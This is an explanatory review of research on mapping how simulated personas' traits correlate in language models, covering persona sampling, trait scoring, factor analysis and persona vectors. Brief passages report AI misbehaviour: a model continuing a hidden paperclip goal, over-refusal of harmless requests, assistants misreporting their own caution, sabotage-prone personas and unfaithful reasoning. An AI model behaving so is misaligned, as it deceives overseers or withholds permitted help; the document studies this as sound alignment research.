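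The stories clearly improve answers to individual questions, but they improve the correlations that make up a trait map less reliably. On the third survey, the correlations were worse than with the short description, although one-to-one matching reduced the error to 1.026. Even in the best case under greedy matching, the correlation error was more than twice that between two halves of the human sample. In the original Anthology results with greedy matching, the stories beat both short descriptions on individual answers in all three surveys with Llama-3-70B, but in only one with Mixtral-8x22B.

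A trait map is supposed to describe the model's characters, so a poor match to people isn't necessarily a fault. If kindness and caution are more strongly correlated in the model than in the American public, the map should show that. Comparing the personas with people is still useful for checking that each persona behaves like one individual and that the sample is varied enough.

Kang and colleagues show how easily a method can lose the variety in people's answers. They compared how favourably Democrats and Republicans rate Democrats, and found a gap of 1.63 points in human data. A more elaborate system, in which GPT-4o read expert-style reflections on each persona, produced a fairly realistic gap of 1.26. But relative to the spread of the answers, its gap was 3.63, compared with 2.21 for people, which implies that the simulated answers varied less than half as much as the human ones. The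 best base model with interview stories had about the same raw gap, 1.26, but a relative gap of 1.36, which implies that its answers varied more than the human ones.

The same team found that agreement with human answers improved as the pool grew from 2,500 stories to 41,000, and as the interviews grew from one question (598 words on average) to ten (2,107 words). This supports the worry that short descriptions make a model rely on stereotypes, although the tests covered only American party politics.

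Surveys also capture only what personas say. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) had personas play the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money with another. In one human study, Democrats gave 0.66 more to fellow Democrats than to Republicans, and Republicans favoured their own side by 0.65. The base model Qwen-2.5 72B produced gaps of 0.72 and 0.73, respectively, when personas were given life stories, and 1.66 and 0.26 when they were given a list of demographic answers. Results from other models and games matched the human data less closely, but this result suggests that a life story can influence what a persona does as well as its opinions.

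### Why start from a base model

Post-training pulls models towards one character, and this shows when they are supposed to play someone else. Moon and colleagues gave the Pew survey on food and medicine to base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models, using the same stories and greedy matching. Instruction tuning raised the average distance from human answers from 0.227 to 0.413 for Llama-3-70B, and from 0.247 to 0.472 for Mixtral-8x22B. The correlation error rose from 1.07 to 1.85 for Llama and from 0.85 to 1.59 for Mixtral. However, the small base model Llama-3-8B also did poorly, with an average distance of 0.416, slightly worse than the instruction-tuned Llama-3-70B.

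Chat models also write a narrower range of stories. Kang and colleagues found that the stories tended to be about young professionals in or near the technology industry, whatever the intended demographic. In their example, Alex Rivera grows up in Seattle, discovers Python at a summer camp, works at a start-up and volunteers as a coding mentor. Chat models sometimes ignored the persona. When a survey asked whether a partisan would support closing polling stations in areas that favour the other party, DeepSeek-R1 refused to answer on ethical grounds. Such refusals are a serious problem for mapping harmful traits, because they would remove the behaviour the researcher wants to measure.

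More general evidence comes from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Moon and colleagues (2026) report that instruction-tuned models typically have 50% to 100% higher perplexity on Reddit conversations than the base models they came from. This is weaker evidence than the survey comparison, since a model could become worse at predicting Reddit and still be able to simulate all the same personas. Moon and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues (2025), who found that personas written by chat models mention almost no hardship, social difficulty or bad experiences. Moon's team calls this the "Lake Wobegon Effect", after the fictional town where all the children are above average.

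These comparisons come from overlapping teams centred at the University of California, Berkeley, and use fairly old models. Newer base models, trained on more synthetic text, may resemble assistants more closely even before fine-tuning. Anyone building a map could easily check this by sampling a few hundred life stories and counting how often the name Alex Rivera appears.

### Broken stories and what a filter removes

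Base models produce varied personas, but their text is unreliable. Kang and colleagues saw interview answers break off into web code or a credit for hurdy-gurdy sounds. Some narrators began asking the interviewer's questions and answering them. A narrator's background might also change partway through, for example from growing up in California to having always lived in another state. Base models can also ignore instructions. When Moon and colleagues specified a narrator's demographics in advance, base models sometimes wrote about a person who didn't fit them, so the team used a chat model for that version of the method.

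The critic removes many of these failures. In the tests on party politics, filtering reduced the distance from human answers by 41% for Democratic personas and 54% for Republican ones. Some errors remain, however. In one published story, the narrator was born in India but later refers to "white men like myself", and introduces a home in New Jersey with "as mentioned earlier" although no earlier answer mentions it. The most common ten-token sequence in the stories was a row of equals signs, which occurred 1,072 times. Building a trait map from such stories would add noise and weaken its correlations, because a persona that changes halfway combines one character's answers on trait A with another's on trait B.

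A stricter filter could also do harm. As Moon and colleagues (2026) point out, real people are often inconsistent, whether from illness or deceit. A critic that rejects every contradiction would tend to remove liars, and without them the map can't show which other traits go with lying.

### The characters that interviews miss

The stories don't represent even the American population accurately. According to the labels inferred by Kang and colleagues, 32% of the narrators are aged 18 to 29, compared with 18% in the US census figures, and only 13% are 50 to 64, compared with 25%. People with no more than a high-school education make up 22% of the narrators and 38% of the public. The narrators also use much of the same wording. The phrase "in a small town in" appears 1,623 times, and a stock list of fruits, vegetables, whole grains and lean proteins recurs. Matching can correct the age and education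 figures, but it can't add experiences that no story contains.

For a study of misalignment, the larger gap is among characters who aren't survey respondents, such as fictional villains and AI systems. In an example from *The persona selection model*, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about taking care not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued with the goal of making paperclips, the standard example of a runaway AI's goal in writing about AI risk. The researchers consider it very unlikely that post-training encouraged this goal, and think the model drew on AI characters from its training text. One such completion shows that an assistant can take on traits from a fictional machine, but not that Claude has the goal.

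The interview method excludes such characters by design. The critic rejects any answer written in the third person or by a non-human, and its examples of text to reject include a narrator who claims to be an AI model born in 2021. The questions also assume a human life in the United States. None of the ten is about cheating, revenge or power, so a murderer from a crime novel could answer them all and seem pleasant.

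Anonymous authors are missing for a different reason. Someone who writes malicious code or abusive forum posts leaves text that displays a trait but no biography, and might behave quite differently in an interview. Some text has no single author, and a reader's comment on *Concrete research ideas on AI personas* argues that even "Wikipedia article" counts as a persona because it is a recognisable source of text with its own conventions. A survey of simulated Americans also can't show whether some personas are "privileged" in a model, which *Concrete research ideas on AI personas* asks, or whether the personas relevant to alignment are specific to AI, which *A Case for Model Persona Research* says may be true.

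These characters should be included even though they are rare, because fine-tuning can make a rare persona dominant. In the first section's invented example, this happened to a malicious programmer with 2% of the weight after two training examples. But a persona with a weight of one in a thousand would appear only about ten times in a sample of 10,000, too few to measure its traits well.

### A sampling design that includes them

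A better design would divide the population into groups, sample from each one, and then weight the results by group size. Each group needs many different openings, so that no single phrase has too much influence on the results.

| Group | Possible opening |
|---|---|
| Ordinary narrators | An interviewer asks about the person's life |
| Fictional characters | The first pages of a story in which several people want the same thing |
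| AI systems | The log of a shipboard computer as the crew gives it a difficult order |
| Anonymous authors | A heated forum thread, up to the start of an unsigned reply |
| Unspecified assistants | A user's question to "Assistant", with no description or earlier examples |

The opening should set the scene without naming the traits under study. Introducing "a cruel, lying tyrant" would add a correlation between cruelty and dishonesty to the data. If the opening describes only a dispute over an inheritance, the model's continuation determines who lies and whether that person is also cruel. Villains will appear less often, so the researcher will need more stories, but the villains' traits will come from the model.

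Once a character has emerged, the researcher can put it in the same test situations as every other persona and sample several answers to each. The researcher can write these situations as further scenes in the story for a fictional character, or as further threads for a forum author. Some characters from each group are also worth testing in the role of an assistant, because a tyrant in a novel may behave differently when answering customer queries. The critic should reject unreadable text and obvious changes of speaker, but not non-human narrators, unpleasant opinions or lies. Recording how many texts it rejects in each group would show whether the filter is changing the population.

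The number of personas needed depends on how small a correlation the researcher wants to detect. If two traits are unrelated, the standard error of their measured correlation is about 1/√n for n independent personas. With 100 personas it is 0.1, so a measured correlation of 0.15 could easily be chance. With 2,500 it is 0.02. Stories from the same opening resemble one another, so the real error will be somewhat larger. If the researcher also wants to map how traits correlate within a group, such as AI characters, the sample must include enough personas from that group.

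The researcher then has to decide how much each group should count. If S stands for the group, the covariance in the whole population is

Cov(A, B) = E[Cov(A, B | S)] + Cov(E[A | S], E[B | S])

The first term is the average covariance within groups, and the second comes from differences between their averages. Suppose ordinary narrators average 0.1 on cruelty and 0.3 on eloquence, fictional villains average 0.9 and 0.8, and the two traits are uncorrelated within each group. If villains make up 10% of the population, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.036. If the researcher samples both groups equally without correcting for it, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1, nearly three times as large.

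Census weights would be right for imitating a survey but not for predicting the effects of fine-tuning, because the reweighting calculation uses the weight the model gives each character before training, in the kind of text it will be trained on. For an assistant, a rough estimate could come from checking how often the answers of the unspecified assistants in the table resemble those of each other group. This estimate will be uncertain because several kinds of character may answer a simple question the same way, so it makes sense to compute the map under several plausible sets of weights and rely mainly on the correlations that keep their sign in all of them.

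## Scoring the traits and finding common factors

After sampling the personas, a researcher scores each one on every trait and puts the scores in a table with one row per persona and one column per trait. The researcher then calculates how strongly each pair of traits correlates and looks for a few underlying factors that would account for most of the correlations. Scoring mistakes carry through to the factors, and some make unrelated traits appear correlated.

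### Asking the persona about itself

The cheapest way to score a trait is with a questionnaire. The researcher adds a statement such as "I find it hard to forgive people" to the end of a persona's text, with answers numbered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and looks up the probability that the model gives to each number. If these are 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25%, the persona's score is

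1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.25 = 3.7

and the average over a set of similar statements is its score for the trait. Some companies don't reveal these probabilities, in which case the researcher can sample many answers and average them. The results are almost identical. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, put 300 statements to 25 models, 30 times each. For the seven models that reveal probabilities, the two methods gave scores that correlated at 0.999.

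The scores are meaningless, however, if the model's answers don't depend on the statement. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) reports that the smallest version of GPT-2, an early base model, answered every statement with "very accurate", the first option on the list. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, it always answered "very inaccurate". Current base models are far more capable, but it is still worth presenting each statement with the options in both orders and averaging the results.

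Even a model that understands the questions may describe itself inaccurately. Contreras wrote questionnaire statements about behaviour that differs between AI models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, so that a mismatch between self-description and behaviour could not be due to using a questionnaire designed for humans. The 25 models then produced 2,500 answers to ordinary user requests. Three LLM judges rated all the answers for five qualities that the questionnaire also measured, and 151 people rated a subset. On average, the questionnaire scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. For guardedness (caution about requests), the correlation was −0.14, even though the people and the LLM judges largely agreed about which models were guarded (0.63). Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while the human raters placed it almost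 two standard deviations above average. The correlation was highest for verbosity (0.40), but the questionnaire's verbosity score hardly predicted how many words a model would write (0.12).

These were post-trained assistants, and post-training may teach an assistant to describe itself as careful and helpful however it behaves. The personas of a base model haven't had this training, so their answers may be more accurate. But some of these personas are dishonest, and they may well claim to be honest. For the traits that matter most to safety, a persona's behavior is better evidence than its self-description.

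### Judging what the persona does

The alternative is to put the persona in a situation, sample several open-ended answers, and have an LLM judge score them. Hunter and colleagues scored their 24 traits this way, with 3,683 test questions in all. The judge first rated whether an answer contained any evidence about the trait. A recipe for lentil soup, for example, contains no evidence about punitiveness. The team discarded answers that failed this check, and the judge scored the rest from 0 to 100 against a written description of the trait.

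They then converted each score s into ln(q / (1 − q)), where q = (s + 0.5) / 101. This stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 98 to 100 counts about twenty times as much as a rise from 50 to 52. Without it, a large relative change in a rare behaviour would count for little. However, it also magnifies small inconsistencies in the judge's scores at the extremes.

When a second LLM judge rescored 1,200 of the answers, its scores had a rank correlation with the first judge's of 0.92 overall and between 0.69 and 0.95 for individual traits. Hunter and colleagues compared the judge with human raters only through spot checks. In Contreras's study, the average correlation between LLM judges and people was 0.51. Noise in the human ratings explains part of the disagreement, but length also seems to have influenced the judges. Their verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared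 with 0.44 for the human ratings.

Contreras also found that LLM judges' ratings matched the models' self-descriptions more closely than human ratings did. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, questionnaire scores correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. With 25 models, this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, several LLM judges could agree with one another and with the questionnaire and all be wrong, so adding another LLM judge can't replace having people rate a sample of the answers.

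### From scores to factors

To compare traits measured on different scales, the researcher standardises each column of the table by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlations between all pairs of columns form the correlation matrix. The middle columns of the following table show an invented matrix for five traits.

| Trait | Spite | Cruelty | Boasting | Risk-taking | Ambition | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 |
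|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | 1 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cruelty | 0.72 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Boasting | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Risk-taking | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Ambition | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

A *factor* is a quantity that nobody measures directly, but that would explain why certain traits go together if it varied from persona to persona. A trait's *loading* on a factor is the weight of that factor in the trait's score. Here one might call the first factor hostility and the second boldness. The standardised score z of trait j is then a weighted sum of the two, plus a remainder e that is peculiar to the trait:

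z_j = λ_j1 F_1 + λ_j2 F_2 + e_j

where λ (lambda) stands for a loading. When the factors are uncorrelated, as they are here, the correlation between two traits is the product of their loadings on factor 1 plus the product of their loadings on factor 2. For boasting and risk-taking this is 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, as in the table. The squares of a trait's loadings add up to the share of its variation that the factors explain. For boasting that is 0.09 + 0.36 = 45%, and the other 55% is specific to boasting or is measurement error.

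The saving grows with the number of traits. A map of 24 traits has 276 different correlations, while three factors would summarise them in 72 loadings.

The data don't determine which factors to use. If two factors are drawn as axes and each trait as a point, one can rotate the axes to any angle and the new loadings will reproduce the correlations equally well. Researchers usually choose a rotation in which each trait loads mainly on one factor, because the factors are then easier to name. The varimax method keeps the axes at right angles, so the factors stay uncorrelated. Oblimin lets the angle between the axes vary, so the factors can correlate. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) recommends starting with a method like oblimin, since psychological factors are seldom independent, and switching to varimax only if the factors are nearly uncorrelated. Hunter and colleagues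 used varimax and found three factors across models that they had prompted or trained to show particular traits.

The number of factors is also partly a matter of judgement. One common test keeps any factor that explains more than a factor in random data of the same size would. In Contreras's data, this test kept many small factors that apparently came from the method of measurement. Contreras settled on five, partly because they reappeared almost unchanged when either half of the questionnaire runs was analysed alone. These are the five qualities that barely predicted behaviour, so even highly repeatable factors can be poor predictors of what a model will do.

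### Chance and noise

The standard error of a correlation r measured across n personas is about (1 − r²) / √(n − 1). The simpler rule of 1/√n holds only for unrelated traits. For a correlation of 0.3 and 400 personas, the standard error is 0.046, so the true value probably lies between 0.21 and 0.39. This is precise enough to show that the two traits are related, but not that they are less closely related than another pair with a correlation of 0.35.

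Twenty-four traits form 276 pairs, so even if none of the traits were related, about 14 correlations would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. With 400 personas, any correlation above about 0.10 is significant at that level. Dividing the 5% by 276 raises the threshold to about 0.19, which makes even one false positive unlikely but misses some real, weak connections. Another option is to search for correlations in half of the personas and check them in the other half.

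Noise in the scores has a different effect, which is to make real correlations look weaker. The *reliability* of a trait's scores is the share of their variation that reflects lasting differences between personas. One can estimate it by scoring every persona twice with different questions and correlating the results. The correlation one observes is then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

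If two traits have a true correlation of 0.5 and both scales have a reliability of 0.7, the map will show a correlation of 0.35 on average, however many personas the researcher samples. Adding questions brings the result closer to 0.5, because doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to about 0.82. The researcher can also divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, but this magnifies the sampling error too.

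Traits that are easy to measure will therefore seem to have more connections than traits that are hard to measure. Noise in the scores for A also shrinks the regression slope of B on A, which is used to predict how much B will change when a developer trains A. If the scores for A have a reliability of 0.7, the slope and the predicted side effect will both be 30% too small.

### Correlations that come from the scoring

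Some personas agree with almost any statement. If every statement describes having a trait, such a persona scores high on all of them, and unrelated traits appear correlated. The usual remedy is to make about half the statements describe lacking the trait ("I forgive people easily") and subtract those answers from 6. For example, the GPT-2 model that always chose the first option, "very accurate", got the top score on 56% of the statements and the bottom score on the other 44%, which comes close to cancelling out.

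LLM judges can introduce a similar error when one attractive quality influences their other ratings, which psychologists call the halo effect. A judge might rate an eloquent answer as kinder and more honest than a clumsy one with the same content. If eloquence accounts for a fifth of the variation in both scores, two otherwise unrelated traits will show a correlation of 0.2. Scoring each trait in a separate request to the judge may reduce this effect. Scoring the two traits on different answers is safer still, because one unusually polished reply can't raise both scores. However, this doesn't help with a persona that is always eloquent.

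Questions can also involve two traits. "Would you lie to protect a friend?" concerns both honesty and loyalty, so using it to measure both creates a negative correlation between the two scores. To find such overlaps, Hunter and colleagues wrote a high-trait and a low-trait answer to every question and scored each answer on every other trait. They removed questions whose two answers differed considerably on more than one unintended trait, and had a model rewrite them. If modest people usually sound honest, though, a strict filter could produce a test of modesty that contains no hint of honesty and may no longer measure modesty as it normally occurs.

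A way of answering can even look like the most important factor in the data, and be mistaken for a general personality factor. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires on subjects from empathy to mindfulness. A single component, meaning the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models. The team then had people rate the content of 289 questions. The component was related to whether agreeing meant claiming an inner life and, in the opposite direction, to whether agreeing made the respondent look good. These ratings explained only 22.1% of the variation between questions, so much about the component remains unclear.

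A population that mixes human narrators with AI characters could easily produce the same pattern, because an AI character such as a ship's computer won't report a racing heart, however anxious it is. It would be sensible to check whether any large factor in such a map also appears within each group.

### Four factors in an assistant's conversations

*Persona Cartography* (Baines et al., 2026) goes through this whole sequence and then trains a model to move along one of the resulting factors. Its population was 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the assistant, and a simulated user who had one of 25 characters and followed one of 100 scripted scenarios. After each conversation, the assistant answered 72 two-choice questions. Factor analysis with oblimin rotation produced four factors: tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution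 (care about claiming to know things). Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the questions for one factor agree, was between 0.72 and 0.87, where 1 would be perfect. The factors partly reappeared in other models.

None of the four factors is about malice or deceit, probably because every conversation came from the same assistant rather than from the many characters of a base model. The analysis therefore describes how one character's manner changes from user to user. Post-training had presumably made spite and dishonesty rare in that assistant, and a trait that hardly varies can't form a factor. Users may also cause some of the correlations. An angry user might make the assistant both warmer in tone and less inclined to take the initiative, which would correlate the two traits even if neither affects the other. These factors may be useful for describing assistants, but they don't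 map the traits of a base model.

Baines and colleagues next trained *adapters*, small sets of weight changes that a developer can add to a model, scale, or reverse. They trained one adapter to raise initiative, the factor that explained the most variation, and another to lower it. The first worked well, while the second was weaker and less specific. Both lowered epistemic caution. If a correlation between initiative and epistemic caution had caused this side effect, the two adapters should have moved epistemic caution in opposite directions. Something else must have contributed, and the training procedure is a likely candidate.

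Most of the training experiments concerned the Big Five, with one adapter to raise each trait and one to lower it. For each adapter, the team gave a larger "teacher" model a description of the target trait and instructed it to keep the other four constant. The teacher wrote pairs of answers, one to imitate and one to avoid. The team trained Llama to prefer the first answer in each pair, then trained it on its own reflections and conversations in character. They measured the results with a multiple-choice questionnaire and an LLM judge calibrated against a human-validated panel.

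Each of the ten adapters changed its own trait the most, but the other traits changed too, despite the instructions. Baines and colleagues suggest that the teacher may associate certain traits with each other and pass these associations on through its answers, or that the traits may already be correlated in Llama's earlier training data. The procedure also had effects of its own. A control adapter, trained with instructions not to vary any of the five traits, had a large effect on how often Llama apologised when wrongly accused of a mistake. This effect was almost as large as that of the adapter for higher agreeableness. Without the control, one might have attributed the agreeableness adapter's whole effect to agreeableness.

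Several of the cross-trait effects matter for safety. Lowering agreeableness made Llama more likely to comply with harmful requests. Raising it made the model harder to trick into complying, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Adding the adapter for higher conscientiousness preserved that resistance and removed most of the unnecessary refusals, although that adapter alone had almost no effect on such refusals. A table of pairwise correlations cannot represent this kind of interaction. Other combinations were simpler. Combining the adapters for lower conscientiousness and higher extraversion left each of those two traits close to where its own adapter would have put it, but the effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

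The team averaged the weights of the base and assistant versions of Llama in different proportions and applied the adapters to the mixtures. The adapters still worked when the assistant version made up only a quarter of the mixture. Closer to the base model, the results got worse, though this may only be because such a model can't answer multiple-choice questions properly. The team had the same difficulty with a model trained entirely on text from before 1930. It answered multiple-choice questions with digits when the software expected letters, so the team could use only its open answers, which a judge scored.

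### Do simulated personas have human trait correlations?

If a model learned its personas from human writing, their traits might correlate much as people's traits do. *The Illusion of Debiasing* tests this with its 729 combinations of HEXACO settings. Because the instructions for different traits are independent, any correlation in the questionnaire scores must come from the model. The paper compares the 15 correlations among the six traits with the same 15 in samples of 100 people. The two sets correlated at 0.43 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.06 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The same comparison between two separate samples of 100 people gave 0.56.

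The human figure is low mainly because samples of 100 are noisy, and using it as a benchmark makes DeepSeek look better than it should. The human figure compares two noisy human samples, while the model comparison uses only one. A model with exactly the right correlations would score roughly √0.56, or 0.75.

The same paper divides the change in each unprompted trait by the change in the prompted one and compares the result with the human regression slope, which tests nearly the same forecast that a trait map would make. With prompts for a low level of a trait, the side effects moderately resembled the human pattern in all three models tested, with cosines of about 0.55. With prompts for a high level, the resemblance disappeared, and the cosines ranged from about zero to −0.29. A single slope therefore can't describe both directions. One possible reason is that an assistant may already be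 near the top of the scale for honesty and agreeableness, which would leave little room for a prompt to raise them.

Real people's answers seem to be a better starting point than short descriptions. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, used data from 2,058 people who completed 15 questionnaires. They gave a model one person's answers to one questionnaire and had it fill in another as that person. They repeated this for 40 people and compared the resulting correlation between the two questionnaires with the one in the full human panel. Across 139 such pairs, the simulated and human correlations agreed at 0.70 to 0.73 in three different models, and had the same sign in 83% to 87% of cases. Correlations from only 40 real people agreed with those of the full panel at 0.81, so the models came fairly close to what this sample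 size allows.

The sizes of the correlations were less accurate, with an average error of 0.19 to 0.32. Sampling 40 people would by itself produce an average error of about 0.13 for weak correlations. Lee and Wang didn't test a simpler statistical method, so it is unclear how much of the agreement requires a language model.

The simulated correlations also often depended on which questionnaire the researchers started from. In Qwen3.8, personas built from people's empathy answers showed a correlation of 0.63 between empathy and conscientiousness, but personas built from their conscientiousness answers showed a correlation of −0.41. Agreement between the two directions was about 0.7 in the other two models but only 0.14 in Qwen3.8. If a model drew its personas from one fixed population, as the reweighting account assumes, the starting trait should not affect the sign of the correlation. A trait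 map built by specifying one trait and measuring another should therefore include both directions.

Correlations can also reflect a model's stereotypes about groups of people. In *The Personality Trap*, researchers gave models the answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to invent a matching person. GPT-4o made 29% of these people non-binary with the original answers, and 89% after the researchers changed the answers to maximise psychoticism. With GPT-3.5, the share was below 1% in both cases. The connection is a real property of GPT-4o and might affect how fine-tuning generalises, but it is clearly not a fact about people that any model would learn from enough text.

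Simulated personas may also differ too little from one another. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a background. With these details added, the average distance between the personas' activations fell by 54% in the assistant Qwen3-8B and by 23% in its base version. Groups that disagreed strongly in surveys also often gave similar answers when simulated. The highest correlation between human and simulated disagreement was only 0.30, from the base version of Qwen3-8B.

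This study did not measure correlations between traits, and personas with similar activations can still behave differently. But if rich descriptions do make personas more alike, there is less real variation for a trait map to detect, and noise makes up more of the variation that remains. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer life stories improved the match with human answers. The results may differ because a base model wrote those stories, so the details fitted together, whereas Bhattacharyya's team combined attributes from a list.

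### How compact could a map be?

The factors found so far look rather different from the Big Five, though the original hope was to find something similar for language models. Contreras's five factors did not correlate reliably with the Big Five, and the four in *Persona Cartography* describe an assistant's manner. *The Assistant Axis* found that the main direction of variation among its role vectors corresponds to how close a role is to the default assistant, which has no obvious human counterpart. There may also be many more than five dimensions, since *PersonaManifold* (2026) estimated that persona activations vary along 15 to 23 in each of three models.

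Some alignment researchers hope that about a thousand dimensions could describe how a model's behaviours are connected, though they don't expect a single axis from good to evil. A thousand would be far too many for a personality test, but very few compared with the trillions of weights in a large model. If developers knew these dimensions, they would only have to find a good position in that space, instead of specifying the right behaviour for every situation. They might then need fewer training examples and could take more care over each one.

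The same researchers see serious problems with this. Training that fixes a model's position on the known dimensions might push bad behaviour into dimensions that nobody measures. For example, training a model to ignore cues that encourage sycophancy can make its written reasoning a less accurate account of how it reached its answer. Like Marks and colleagues, they also doubt whether the structure from pre-training will survive heavier post-training and whether personas account for all of a model's behaviour.

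The number of dimensions also depends on what researchers choose to measure. A questionnaire with no questions about revenge can't reveal a factor for vengefulness. Estimates based on activations avoid this limit but still depend on which personas are in the sample.

Factor analysis is also poorly suited to rare traits, which are often the dangerous ones. Suppose one persona in a thousand would sabotage its user's work, every saboteur is dishonest, and half of all personas are dishonest. The correlation between sabotage and dishonesty is only 0.03, because very few dishonest personas are saboteurs. Factor analysis would treat sabotage as unrelated to everything else and leave it out of the summary. Fine-tuning can make a rare persona dominant, so a compact map needs a separate list of rare, harmful traits.

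## Contrastive prompts and persona vectors

A sample of ordinary personas contains few saboteurs, so it provides little information about sabotage. Contrastive prompting avoids this by asking for the trait directly. The researcher runs the same questions under one prompt that calls for a trait and another that calls for its opposite, then compares the answers. Comparing the model's activations instead of its words gives a persona vector for the trait. With a vector for every trait, the researcher can fill in a trait map with the cosine similarities between the vectors, without sampling a population of personas. This map is fairly quick to make, but a cosine between two vectors is harder to interpret than a correlation between two sets of scores.

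### How to extract a persona vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in July 2025, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. According to Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary for general readers, they applied it to two small assistants, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They concentrated on three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used the same procedure for the Big Five. It has seven steps:

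1. The researcher writes a short description of the trait.
2. A language model turns the description into five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that an assistant receives before the user's first message), forty questions and a scoring guide. For impoliteness, one prompt might tell the model to be harsh, and its partner might tell it to stay respectful. The questions should invite the trait without mentioning it.
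3. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The other half are for testing the finished vector.
4. An LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researcher discards answers that did not follow the prompt.
5. For each remaining answer, the researcher records the activations at every token and averages them. A model processes text in a few dozen stages, called layers, and each layer has its own activations.
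6. The researcher averages over all the answers that show the trait, does the same for the opposite answers, and subtracts the second average from the first.
7. The researcher repeats the subtraction at several layers and keeps the vector that changes the model's behaviour most when added to its activations.

For layer l, the vector is

v_l = h̄_l⁺ − h̄_l⁻

where h̄_l⁺ is the average activation over answers that show the trait and h̄_l⁻ the average over answers that show its opposite. Both sides answer the same questions, so anything they have in common, such as the topic or the language, cancels out. Every consistent difference between them stays in the vector, whether or not it has anything to do with the trait.

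In the following invented example, an activation has two numbers instead of several thousand. Two cruel answers have activations of (5, 5) and (7, 3), which average (6, 4). Two kind answers have (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The cruelty vector is the difference, (4, 2). If dishonest answers average (5, 6) and honest ones (3, 2), the dishonesty vector is (2, 4). The cosine of the two vectors is

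(4 × 2 + 2 × 4) / (√(4² + 2²) × √(2² + 4²)) = 16 / 20 = 0.8

which means that they are about 37 degrees apart.

Swapping the prompts would give a kindness vector of (−4, −2), the exact reverse of the cruelty vector. Feng and colleagues found strongly negative cosines between opposites such as nervous and calm, but the method makes that result almost inevitable, even though they wrote separate prompts for each trait. Fine-tuning doesn't have this built-in symmetry, and the shifts that Hunter and colleagues recorded for opposite traits did not point in opposite directions.

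The judge's filter matters most for harmful traits, because an assistant may refuse to show them. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for several hundred two-ended scales, such as joyful to miserable. They required at least ten clear answers at each end. When the prompt named only the trait, 255 of 402 scales met this requirement. Of the 54 scales with one morally bad end, 18 had too few answers at that end. The team then added a fictional character to each prompt, for example telling the model that it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. This raised the total to 385 scales and removed all 18 failures. However, Baelish has traits besides cunning, and these can also get into the vector.

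Even answers that pass the filter don't always show the intended trait. Four people rated a sample of this model's answers without knowing which trait the prompt had called for. Of the answers that passed the filter, the raters judged that 79% showed the intended end of the scale, 15% were ambiguous, and 6% showed the opposite end.

A vector can also have little effect on behaviour. When Feng and colleagues added twice the nervousness vector to a model's activations, the judge's average score for nervousness rose from 13 to 97. The same treatment raised self-interest only from 8 to 21, which they attribute to safety training. Any cosine with the self-interest vector should therefore count for less in a map, since it is less clear that the vector captures the trait. (Anthropic also used persona vectors to flag training data likely to change a trait.)

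### Extracting vectors from a base model

A base model has no system prompt, so the researcher must put the trait in the text that the model continues. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) began each prompt with a description of a character named Alex, who either intends to cause harm or is devoted to helping people. The model then completed an unfinished sentence, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". Five pairs of descriptions and 20 sentences gave 100 prompts for each version of Alex. The team cut off each completion after 64 tokens, because a base model doesn't reliably stop on its own, and kept only those that scored at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence.

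The resulting vector represents how the model writes about a character in the third person. An assistant's persona vector comes from first-person answers, so the two could easily have differed.

The team studied when these vectors form by using 17 saved versions of the base model OLMo-3-7B, from 4.2 billion tokens of training to 6.1 trillion. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from each version and tested them by steering that version on new sentences. The first usable vectors appeared after about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pre-training. Before that, the model's text was incoherent or failed to show the trait, so vectors may form earlier than this method can detect. The evil vector reached its full effect almost immediately, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end of pre-training.

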